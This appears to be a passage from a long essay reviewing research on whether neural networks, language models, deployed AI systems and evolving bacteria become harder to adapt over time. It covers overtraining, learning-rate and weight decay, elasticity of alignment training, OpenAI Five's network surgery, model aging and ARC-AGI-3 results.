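The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers used a learning rate (the step size in training) and other settings suited to models starting from scratch. They thought better settings might have overcome the pretrained models' disadvantage, but didn't investigate this. They also said that large models might behave differently.

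### Longer pretraining, worse results after fine-tuning

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared language models at different points in pretraining. They mainly studied OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, whose developers had saved copies throughout a pretraining run of 3 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these copies to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each, and averaged the results of three attempts.

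Before fine-tuning, copies of the model with more pretraining always performed better. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. This decline, called catastrophic overtraining, returned it to roughly the level of a copy pretrained on half as many tokens.

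The effect did not appear in every test. When Springer and colleagues taught the copies to answer questions about images, copies that had trained longer did better at the new task, although they lost more of their other abilities. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they found no catastrophic overtraining at up to 3 trillion tokens.

The learning rate was also a confound. Developers usually lower it as pretraining goes on, so that the model takes smaller steps. All the OLMo-1B copies came from a single run, so the copies saved later had seen more text and had also trained at lower learning rates. Either difference could have made them harder to fine-tune.

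Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens of web text. They did a separate run for each amount of text and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. For a model with 30 million parameters, the longest run used more than 4,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B.

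The researchers first added random noise of a fixed size to these models' weights, without training them further. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Early on, extra pretraining improved the model faster than it increased this sensitivity, so the error measured after adding noise fell. Later, the growing damage outweighed the improvement and the error rose, forming a U-shaped curve. With more noise, the error reached its minimum after less pretraining.

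Springer and colleagues also worked out why this happens in a much simpler network, which has two layers, computes only weighted sums and learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength s removes s² from the error. But the weights that store the pattern also give the noise something more to damage, which adds 2dγ²s to the error, where d is the number of inputs and γ is the size of the noise. Learning the pattern therefore pays only if

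s > 2dγ².

Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 2 removes 4 units of error, and the noise then adds 1. Learning a pattern of strength 0.3 removes 0.09 units and the noise adds 0.15, so the network ends up with more error than if it hadn't learned the pattern. Every pattern it learns after that is weaker still and also increases the error slightly.

Fine-tuning produced a similar pattern. At a fixed learning rate, models with more pretraining lost more of their general ability to predict text. When each model used its best learning rate, very long pretraining eventually hurt performance on the new task for two of the six tasks and general prediction for four. A lower rate could protect what a model already knew, but the model sometimes learned the new task less well.

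Much of this damage is forgetting, which is not evidence of rot on its own. But in these experiments, a change of a given size causes more forgetting in a model that has been trained for longer, much as an edit to the online shop's program breaks more in the program's tenth year than in its first. Hanson said that rotten software is harder to *usefully* change, and a model that can learn to follow instructions only by losing other abilities fits that description. The model could still learn the new task just as quickly, so its learning speed needs a separate test.

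### When more training stops helping

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), of the AI company Zyphra, tested eight models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before starting again with English. The longest runs lasted 48 cycles.

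After each cycle, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how its error fell. They then discarded the copy, so the model never learned Vietnamese. They reset the optimiser, the part of the training program that stores running averages of recent slopes, at the start of every block of text. Any decline in the ability to learn therefore had to come from the weights.

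Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The models with 5 million and 12 million parameters began to decline right after the first cycle, while the one with 83 million parameters kept improving until the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula to these turning points:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks a model reads before it starts to decline.

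The formula predicts that a model with a billion parameters will reach its turning point after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues consider this consistent with the trouble in OLMo-1B. For 7 billion parameters the formula gives about 9 trillion tokens, which would explain why Springer and colleagues saw no problem at 3 trillion. For 100 billion it gives about 16,200 blocks, or 81 trillion tokens. This last estimate is little better than a guess, because such a model is more than 300 times the size of the largest one Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained, and even within the range they tested, the models with 12 million and 53 million parameters fit the curve poorly.

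Because the exponent is below 1, a model with twice as many parameters can be trained on only about 77% more text before it reaches the turning point. By the formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches it after about 1,800 tokens per parameter, and one with 100 billion after about 810. A developer who always used 20 tokens per parameter, once the standard recommendation for making the best use of a given amount of computing, would stay far below both figures. But developers now often train small models for much longer, because that improves a model that is cheap to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, as Springer and colleagues note, and by the formula the turning point for that size is about 10 trillion.

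The turning point is where further training stops making Vietnamese easier for a model to learn. A model past that point can still learn Vietnamese better than it did after its first cycle, which was the baseline the researchers used to measure all progress. For the model with 27 million parameters, the formula gives a turning point of about 90 billion tokens, but the model had trained on about 320 billion before it learned Vietnamese less well than it had after its first cycle. The researchers did not compare any of the models with a new one with random weights, which would have had to learn Vietnamese with no earlier training on any language.

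The effects were also small. The researchers scored each model by the area under its error curve while it learned Vietnamese, so a smaller area is better. At its best, the 53-million-parameter model had reduced this area by 0.5% since its first cycle, and the 314-million-parameter model by a little over 1.5%. Differences between languages often hid the later decline. For example, a model that had just trained on English did better on Vietnamese than one that had just trained on Japanese. The researchers had to smooth the curves and test only after Chinese, German and Russian to see the trend. The area also depends on how well a model predicts Vietnamese before training on it, so some of the decline may reflect a worse starting point rather than slower learning.

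The researchers also trained the three smallest of these models, with up to 27 million parameters, on a steady mixture of all eight languages. These models declined too, although the largest trained on about 475 billion tokens, instead of 320 billion, before it fell behind an earlier version of itself. Sudden switches between languages therefore can't be the whole cause. Parter and colleagues' circuits had also lost their flexibility while their goal stayed the same.

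The researchers couldn't identify the cause. Weights tended to grow, some units became inactive, and some attention heads (the parts of a model that pick out relevant earlier words) focused on very few words or spread evenly over all of them. None of these changes matched the decline in every model. In the 106-million-parameter model, for example, the weights shrank on average for twelve cycles after its learning started to get worse.

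### Learning-rate decay

Lowering the learning rate does more than make an experiment hard to interpret. It may cause much of the fragility itself.

Sharpness measures how steeply a network's error curves upwards around the low point that training has reached. On a simple bowl-shaped curve with sharpness h, one step of gradient descent at learning rate η changes the distance x from the bottom to

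(1 − ηh)x.

The network's distance from the valley floor shrinks only if the valley's sharpness, h, is less than 2/η, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, the network can settle only in valleys with a sharpness below 200, because it jumps out of sharper ones. At 0.001, the limit is 2,000. A lower rate lets the network reach the floor of a narrow valley, which improves its score. But if its weights later change by a given amount, its error rises more than it would in a wide valley.

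Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that this decay in the learning rate, rather than the amount of text alone, drives catastrophic overtraining. They acknowledge that nobody has proved that the 2/η rule applies to language models. To estimate sharpness, they added random noise to the weights of saved checkpoints from five models and measured how much the predictions changed.

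Two of those models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, were especially useful because their developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped when the rate began to fall. Until then, extra pretraining had not increased how much fine-tuning shifted the model's internal representations. This does not fit well with the theory that a system rots simply because it keeps adapting.

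The learning rate during fine-tuning also matters. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at several rates. Among versions that fitted the training examples equally well, those trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities. The researchers recommend the smallest rate that still teaches the new task. But they did not report how well the versions followed unseen instructions, so they could not say how much of that ability is worth giving up to prevent forgetting. They also caution that they have only correlational evidence that decay causes sharpness.

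Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the learning rate schedule directly in *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, keeping the learning rate constant to the end for some and lowering it to a tenth of its maximum or to zero for others. They then fine-tuned every model to follow instructions, trying a wide range of learning rates for each.

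Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with a constant learning rate scored 0.8 points below the best model trained with a falling rate. After fine-tuning, it scored 1.1 points above it. With a constant rate, the smaller model went from 1.7 points behind to 0.3 ahead, and from 1.5 behind to 0.7 ahead when its pretraining was extended to 2 trillion tokens. In the smaller model's original runs, falling rates made it two to three times as sharp as the constant rate did.

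Yano and colleagues call the flatter models more adaptable, while Rofin and colleagues describe the sharper ones as more plastic. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in what they measure. A sharp model changes a lot in response to a little training, so it readily learns new things and forgets old ones. Yano and colleagues' final score includes a broad test of knowledge, so a model that forgets loses points.

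Learning-rate decay does not fully explain why models become harder to change. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the rate constant after a short warm-up at the start of each block, and their models still became worse at learning Vietnamese. The small models that Springer and colleagues trained all finished at the same rate, but all had gone through a decay to zero, and the longer runs spent more time at low rates. Those runs show that long pretraining with decay makes a model fragile, but not whether extra text alone would. Testing that would require pretraining small models at a constant rate for different lengths of time and measuring both how fast they learn and how much they forget.

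### Branching from an earlier checkpoint

A developer can get the better score that comes from lowering the learning rate and still keep an adaptable model. Suppose a company trains a model at a constant rate and saves a checkpoint just before lowering it. The company lowers the rate in a copy, fine-tunes that copy and releases it. A year later, when it has new text, it trains a second copy from the saved checkpoint instead of the released model. It uses the old, high rate for this training and lowers the rate again at the end.

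Yano and colleagues tried something close to this. Developers now often add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and fine-tuning, which trains the model on a smaller, carefully chosen set of text. The researchers began this stage from two kinds of checkpoint with 8 billion parameters, one pretrained at the full learning rate throughout and the other with the rate lowered to a tenth after most of pretraining. When they lowered the rate to zero during mid-training, the model pretrained at the full rate throughout scored 5.6 points higher at the end of the stage.

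The undecayed checkpoint's advantage was less consistent after fine-tuning. Yano and colleagues made this comparison six times, varying model size, the length of the smaller model's pretraining, and whether the learning rate fell during mid-training. The undecayed checkpoint gave a better final model in five cases, by 0.7 to 2.4 points, and a worse one in the sixth, by 0.3 points.

Branching closely resembles Hallowell's proposal that designers keep a plain base version to return to. Saving a checkpoint costs very little compared with pretraining. But the company has to repeat all the fine-tuning, and the new branch lacks anything the released model learned after the split. The owners of the online shop could also go back to their first year's program, but they would lose ten years of features. Branching suits a language model because the model acquires most of its knowledge before the split.

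### Weight decay

Weight decay has a similar name to learning-rate decay but is a separate setting. At every step of training, it shrinks all the weights slightly:

new weight = updated weight − learning rate × λ × old weight.

The usual value of λ is 0.1. If the learning rate is 0.001, each step shrinks every weight by 0.01%, not counting the gradient update.

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters with different values of weight decay (λ), then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. With 20 tokens of pretraining per parameter, error after pretraining was lowest at a λ between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model. Scores after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks were best at a λ of 1.0 for all four models, ten times the usual setting.

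They also trained a billion-parameter model for longer, on 140 tokens per parameter. The usual value of 0.1 then gave the lowest error after pretraining, but 0.3 gave the best reasoning scores after fine-tuning. A developer who judged models only by pretraining error would have picked the less adaptable one.

This is part of Hanson's pattern, since the version that performs better now adapts less well later. But two models of the same age can differ in this way because their developers chose different settings, so the difference isn't due to age. Developers can also correct the problem without redesigning anything if they accept a slightly worse model before fine-tuning.

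Whether weight decay would prevent catastrophic overtraining is less clear. OLMo-1B was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, over twenty times as many as in the longest run by Han and colleagues. In their experiments, the best weight decay value (λ) fell as training got longer, and they think it may fall further. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for all their models. A higher value might delay the turning points, but they did not test this.

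### Models that return to earlier behaviour

Developers usually finish a language model with alignment training, which is fine-tuning meant to make it helpful and prevent harmful answers. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models resist this training and easily return to their earlier behavior. They call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more when the pair is pulled.

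In this comparison, the amount of data is the stiffness of the spring:

amount of data × change in the model's fit to that data = the same for both datasets.

If a model has had 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, then by this rule a little further training would disturb its fit to the alignment data 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The program that estimated how often a coin lands heads behaved similarly, because a long record outweighs a short one. But the derivation assumes the model learned both datasets together. In practice, developers put alignment training last, and catastrophic forgetting usually affects what a model learned earlier.

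Ji and colleagues tested resistance by fine-tuning three Llama models on three datasets and saving a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, the training error was lower when a later copy was trained on an earlier copy's answers, which moved it back towards the original model. The gap was sometimes large (0.167 against 0.235) and sometimes almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721). However, the two directions used different answers for training, and those from the less tuned copies may simply have been easier to predict.

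In their other, more direct experiment, they used 1,000 to 10,000 examples to train models either to write positive film reviews or to give safe answers, then trained the same models the opposite way with 100 to 2,000 examples. The models given the most initial training scored highest at first, but their scores dropped fastest and ended up lower than the others'. The decline slowed after the first steep drop.

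Ji and colleagues found that the drop was steeper in larger models when they compared versions of Qwen with 0.5 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also compared copies of TinyLlama, another small open model, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The drop was steeper in the later copies, which lost their positive training sooner.

The TinyLlama result agrees with what Springer and colleagues found in OLMo-1B, although the older copies of OLMo-1B lost more of what they had learned in pretraining, while those of TinyLlama lost more of what they had learned since. Both results would follow if a given amount of training disturbs an older model more. Both comparisons may share a flaw, because if TinyLlama's learning rate fell during training, as is usual, its older copies had trained at lower rates as well as for longer.

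If a few hundred examples can reverse a model's behavior, the model is easy to change in the ordinary sense. But the change doesn't last, whereas a software patch stays until somebody removes it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that models revert mostly because of training examples that are far from what the aligned model would have predicted. An owner might therefore keep more of the alignment by leaving such examples out of later training.

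The models in all these experiments learned by imitating examples, but companies also use reinforcement learning. A model trained that way might stop producing kinds of answer that aren't rewarded, including some that later training would need to build on. Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, and none of the other teams tested whether it makes a language model harder to retrain. Rofin and colleagues cite research by Shenfeld and colleagues on why one form of reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but a model could keep its old skills and still produce a narrower range of answers.

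### Old models against new ones

Nearly all the harm in these studies appears when researchers compare a model with an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The longer-trained model usually does much better than a new one.

Hernandez and colleagues, who reported ossification, were mainly studying this advantage. They measured it as the extra Python that a new model would need in order to match a pretrained one:

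extra data = k × (characters of Python)^0.18 × (number of parameters)^0.38,

where k is about 19,000 for a model that has read only English text. In one of their examples, a model with 40 million parameters learned from 300,000 characters of Python, about as much as a short book. Its pretraining was worth roughly 1,000 times as much Python as it had been given.

Under the formula, a model with ten times as many parameters gets about 2.4 times as much benefit. With ten times as much Python, the benefit per character falls to between a sixth and a seventh of what it was. The formula holds only up to about a tenth of the Python that the model would need to get close to its best performance. Ossification appeared only when there was enough Python to train a good model on Python alone.

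Most people who fine-tune a language model have too little data to train a new one. A hospital with a few thousand patient letters, for example, cannot train a new model on them, because the model would first have to learn the language they are written in. Even a pretrained model that has been trained well past the point where it adapts best will start far ahead of a new one. When Hernandez and colleagues increased the number of parameters without adding more Python data, the new models soon stopped improving, while the pretrained ones kept getting better.

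Pretraining on similar data helps more. When half of the pretraining text was code in other programming languages, the head start was about ten times as large for a model trained on almost no Python.

The easiest alternative to an overtrained model is therefore an earlier checkpoint of the same model. For OLMo-1B, going back from 3 trillion tokens to 2.3 trillion would recover the lost 3% without extra training, if someone had saved that checkpoint. People who use a company's released model may not have this option, since many companies publish only the final version.

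Larger models also seem to stay adaptable for longer, though Hanson expects an architecture to become harder to change as it grows. Larger models were trained on more text before they became worse at learning Vietnamese, and catastrophic overtraining appeared with 1 billion parameters but not with 7 billion. The exception is that Ji and colleagues saw a steeper drop when they reversed the training of larger Qwen models. Larger models may therefore lose their most recent training faster even if they keep learning quickly for longer.

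## AI systems kept in training or in use for long periods

Researchers built most of the networks in these experiments only to study them. Companies also adapt working AI systems to changes, because training a new system from scratch can take months. The best-documented case is OpenAI Five, a network that played the video game Dota 2.

### A network carried through twenty changes

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five, each trying to destroy the other's base. OpenAI Five learned it mainly by playing against itself, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes its ten-month training run. During that time the game's publisher released new versions, and the researchers kept changing what the network could observe and do. They had to alter the network about every two weeks, far too often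 to train a new one each time, so they used a set of tools they called surgery to fit the trained network into each new design without making it play worse.

Suppose a layer has 100 units and the researchers want 150. They give the 50 new units random incoming weights and set the outgoing weights to zero. The next layer then receives exactly the same signals as before, so the network plays as it did, and further training can move the new weights away from zero if the units are useful. A new observation, such as the time until an item appears on the map, gets zero weights too. If W holds the old weights, x the old inputs and z the new ones, then

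W·x + 0·z = W·x.

Other changes were harder, such as doubling the network's memory layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units. The researchers gave the new units random weights small enough not to harm play. With zero weights, the new units would have been identical, and training could never have made them different.

They phased in new actions by gradually raising the share of training games that included them from none to all. In one attempt they skipped this step and gave the network immediate control of "buyback", which returns a dead hero to the game for a price. The network used buyback worse than the old hand-written rule had. It then began adjusting its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its play got much worse. This resembles Hanson's account of matched changes, since one new part forced changes in many others.

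More than twenty surgeries on OpenAI Five succeeded, and many others failed. The last major one came eight days before the match against the champions, when a new version of the game added items and abilities. After nine months of changes, the network could still adjust to a new version in about a week. The researchers trained it with PPO, the same method Dohare and colleagues used to train the simulated ant that lost the ability to walk. OpenAI Five never collapsed in a comparable way, though the researchers sometimes had to go back to an earlier copy.

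Surgery could add parts to the network but seldom remove them. When the researchers no longer wanted an observation, they left its input in place and fed it a constant. One abandoned experiment left behind 128 numbers that no longer served a purpose. A team member discovered by chance that setting them to zero improved the network, which then won about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. Random changes to them always made it worse, and nobody could explain why zero helped. Much as Hanson would expect, training had not cleared away this remnant of an old design, though the team could remove it with a single edit.

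### Old network against new

After the match, the researchers trained a second network, called Rerun, from random weights. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with about 770 for the original by the time of the match. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when the researchers stopped it. They wrote that the original had "plateaued at a weaker skill level".

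Rerun had other advantages over the old network, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that a long history of adaptation had damaged the old one. From its first day, Rerun trained on the final version of the game, with the final design and well-chosen settings that the researchers had worked out during the original run. The old network, OpenAI Five, began with 43 million parameters and reached 157 million only after eight weeks. The researchers also experimented on it during training, and changed its learning rate frantically just before a tournament in August 2018.

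OpenAI Five also had only 17 days in the final version of the game before the researchers switched it off, while Rerun had eight weeks. To find out whether OpenAI Five's history had made it less adaptable, the researchers would have had to train it in that version for another two months, with Rerun's settings. If it had still been far behind Rerun, that would have been good evidence of rot.

The old network's history helped it handle Divine Rapier, a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, so the enemy can pick it up. When the researchers included the item from the start of the new run, the network began to get worse as it used the item more. When they repeated the experiment with the item banned, the network kept improving. OpenAI Five had trained for five months before the item was introduced and had no such trouble, possibly because by then it was learning from the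 whole team's reward instead of each hero's own.

Whether training a new network from scratch saved compute depended on how often the design was changing. Berner and colleagues estimate that twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of 10. If each restart had used as much compute as Rerun, the total would have been about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, almost four times as much as the original run. But once the design had settled, a single restart used a fifth of the old network's compute and produced a much better player. Similarly, the owners of a program might patch it while its requirements keep changing and rewrite it once the requirements settle.

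### Predictors that nobody updates

Many AI systems get no further training once they are in use. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied how the accuracy of such systems changes with time since training, which they call the model's age. They tested four common types of model, including a neural network and a form of linear regression, on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices.

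For each combination of model and data, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one they trained a model on a year of data ending on a random date, then tested it on data from a later date and calculated

relative error = squared error at the later date / squared error at deployment.

A model whose squared error rises from 4 to 10 has a relative error of 2.5. Accuracy declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations, sometimes suddenly. On one set of weather data, the neural network predicted well for about a year before its errors rose sharply, while the linear regression stayed accurate throughout.

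This "AI aging" is dormant rot. A frozen model always performs the same calculation, so its errors can grow only because new cases differ from those it learned from. Vela and colleagues argue that changes in the data can't fully explain the aging, because some models cope with the same changes much better than others. But that difference shows only that the choice of model affects how much harm a change does.

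Each deployment in the simulations used a newly trained model, which typically started out accurate whatever the date. The researchers never retrained an old model, so their results don't show whether age made the models harder to retrain. *Dyport*, a benchmark for programs that predict biomedical discoveries, has the same limitation. Every program trained on data up to 2015 got steadily worse at predicting discoveries from 2016 to 2022, but that shows only that the programs needed newer data.

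Retraining can still be difficult. A hospital has to notice that its predictions are getting worse, collect the correct answers for recent patients and check that the new version can still do everything the old one could. It also has to decide how far back its data should go. When Vela and colleagues trained the neural network on three months of weather instead of a full year, its errors rose and fell much more with the seasons. A longer record includes more seasons but also more outdated cases, the same trade-off as with the coin-tossing program.

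### Building on an old base or starting again

Language model developers usually spend months pretraining a base model, release several products built on it, and then pretrain another. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, a blog post, tries to work out which products share a base model by testing what they know about dated events. It estimates that Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards all come from one pretraining run, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has a different base from GPT-5.5. These are an outsider's guesses, and the post warns that some could be completely wrong.

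Developers seldom say publicly whether they trained a new model from scratch or built it on an existing base. One exception is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called the model code-named Spud "a new pre-train" in an interview quoted in Big Technology's April 2026 article *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* He expected it to follow instructions better and solve much harder problems. OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, the company had last retrained a base from scratch for GPT-4.5.

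Raschka (2026) reports in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI later published measurements of how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, predict code they have not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and a large improvement starting with GPT-5.3. The early lack of improvement would be consistent with OpenAI reusing old base models, but a new base model could also score about the same as an old one. The improvement also began before GPT-5.5, so if The Next Web is right, OpenAI may have improved an existing base model by pretraining it further.

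A developer may also start again because pretraining has become cheaper. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic claims to have matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computing, for roughly $500,000. If these self-reported figures are right, a developer could do better to replace an older base model, even one that still learns as readily as ever.

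Other companies extend an existing model. In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, the technology writer Ben Lorica (2026) describes the approach at Thomson Reuters, based on an account from its chief technology officer. The company first tried light fine-tuning, which improved the models on the intended tasks but made them worse at others. It now takes an open model, continues its pretraining on the company's own data and then puts it through several further stages of training.

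Neither Brockman nor Magic cites an old model's resistance to training as a reason to build a new one, so the replacement of base models is limited evidence of rot, for the same reason that software rewrites are.

### Learning without changing the weights

A language model can also adapt while its weights stay fixed, because each word it produces depends on its context, the text of the session so far. If a user writes that a "blick" is a three-legged stool, the model can use the word correctly in its next answer. It loses the word when the session ends, unless someone saves the text and supplies it again.

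ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this kind of learning with puzzle games that come without instructions. A model receives a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out what the actions do and how to win. For each level it completes, it gets

score = (human actions / model's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs 100 actions where the human benchmark is 10 scores only 1%.

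People with no previous experience solved all the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading AI model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By July, Anthropic's Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) repeated that score in late October. These gains came from new models, so they do not show that any one model became more adaptable.

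The second figure in that headline comes from the same model with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The 62.7% is for the Standard harness, which preserves only the notes Astra writes. Another harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With that harness, Astra scored as much as 99.9%, and at its highest reasoning setting it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues claim about 99% for two older Anthropic models on the public games, using a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. They reran low-scoring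 games with the stronger model and kept the better score, and nobody had independently verified the result.

Learning from context avoids rot in the weights because every session starts from the same frozen model, so a thousand earlier games cannot make the next one harder to learn. It works like Hallowell's plain base version, except that restoring it takes no work. But the model also keeps nothing from those games unless it has notes to read, and those can become tangled. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, Astra built a navigation program for a maze game, then added others for combat and moving patrols. In more complicated games it built small software libraries. If a model kept extending such a library from game to game, the code might deteriorate as the agents' programs did in *SlopCodeBench*. Researchers could test this by letting a model play a hundred games while keeping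 all its notes and code, then comparing its performance on a new game with that of a copy that starts with none.

How much a model can learn from context also depends on its earlier training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes tests on a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less in these games than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. A single game is weak evidence, but Parter and colleagues' circuits had the same weakness.

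The software company C3 AI ran into this limit with its own programming system, which does not appear in public training data. According to Lorica, models that could look up the relevant information passed only 11% of the company's coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised the pass rate to around 60%, but each response took about two minutes. C3 AI then turned to training models on its system, which changes their weights and again risks forgetting and lost plasticity.

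## Laboratory evolution and the survival records of species and firms

Biologists who study evolution in bacteria freeze samples during an experiment, much as AI developers save checkpoints. Years later they can thaw an ancestor and grow it in competition with its descendants. Wild species leave only fossils, which show roughly when a lineage appeared and vanished but not how easily it could change. Hanson's claim about species therefore has to rest on two very different kinds of evidence.

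He expects specialised species to readapt less well, like his desert beetle in the jungle. In Minds Almost Meeting, he says that most species die out without giving rise to new ones, and that the few with many descendants tend to be generalists. He thinks some generalist species are an exception to rot because they have gone through a great many changes without losing their ability to adapt.

Hanson argues for the exception by first supposing that every lineage loses a little adaptability each time it adapts. Life as a whole would then have become steadily worse at coping with change and eventually died out. At best, a few species would have survived in "gardens" where conditions hardly ever changed, and their descendants would have had to repopulate the rest of the world repeatedly. The longer ago a lineage had left its garden, the sooner it would die out. Hanson sees no such pattern in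 the history of life, so he concludes that some lineages don't rot.

He doubts that evolution found an efficient way to prevent rot, because the same method could then have produced individual animals that don't age. He thinks it more likely that some lineages have kept accepting a large disadvantage to prevent rot, and that the others died out. One of his readers offered sexual reproduction as an example. A female that reproduces without males has only daughters, so her descendants can multiply up to twice as fast as those of a female that mates. Yet asexual species are mostly found at the tips of the tree of life, which suggests that they do well for a while and then disappear.

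Another reader thought the answer lay in the difference between copying and repair. An organism that repairs itself has to succeed every time. If each repair has a 10% chance of failing, an organism that needs 50 repairs has about a 0.5% chance of surviving them all. A parent that makes 100 copies of itself, each with a 90% chance of being defective, has less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of producing no good ones. The population stays healthy, but only by discarding most of its members, which few companies could afford to do with their software.

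### Bacteria with a new problem to solve

When biologists leave the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in a tube of still broth, it soon splits into specialists. Some form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. In *Adaptation limits diversification of experimental bacterial populations*, Buckling, Wills and Colegrave (2003) took the most common genotypes from evolving populations and let each diversify in isolation. As the populations became fitter over time, they became much less able to split into specialists.

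Although this result resembles Hanson's prediction, further experiments ruled out a decline in the bacteria's intrinsic ability to evolve. If they could still produce new specialists, those specialists may have failed because they had to compete with a resident type that was already very well adapted to the environment. Similarly, a firm with an extremely profitable product may turn down a new one that its engineers could easily build. The bacteria also stayed in the same kind of environment, so the experiment did not test how well they would have adapted to a different one.

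Changing the food is a more direct test. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began growing 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in flasks where glucose was the only food they could use. In 1995 Michael Travisano, Lenski and two colleagues reported that they had taken populations that had spent 2,000 generations on glucose and grown them on another sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations. The populations' fitness on maltose varied widely at first but ended up similar. Their earlier evolution still affected their cell size, which matters less for fitness.

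So specialising on glucose had given some populations a poor start on maltose but hadn't stopped them from catching up. This counts against Hanson's view, although 2,000 generations is short by the standards of Lenski's experiment. The populations also had equally long histories, so comparing them can't show whether a revived frozen ancestor would have adapted to maltose sooner.

Lineages of the same age can differ in how much they can still improve. In 2011 Robert Woods, Lenski and others reported on four clones thawed from an early stage of one of the 12 populations. Two carried mutations that later took over the population, and two came from lineages that died out. The eventual losers were fitter, but when the researchers replayed evolution many times from each clone, the eventual winners tended to improve more. The losers seem to have picked up mutations that made certain later changes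 less useful.

The losing lineages fit part of Hanson's pattern, since they did better at first and adapted less well later. Language models trained with a falling learning rate behaved similarly. But the population as a whole did not rot, because it still contained a more adaptable lineage that could replace the others. A company with only one copy of its program lacks a more adaptable version to switch to.

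### Trade-offs and disuse

Most of the evidence on whether long specialisation destroys other abilities also comes from Lenski's populations. *Dynamics of adaptation and diversification* (Lenski and Travisano, 1994) found that fitness rose quickly for about the first 2,000 generations but barely changed over the last 5,000 of the 10,000 generations. This slowdown is not itself evidence of rot, because a population that has already acquired the most helpful mutations has fewer left to acquire, even if it would adapt quickly to a new food.

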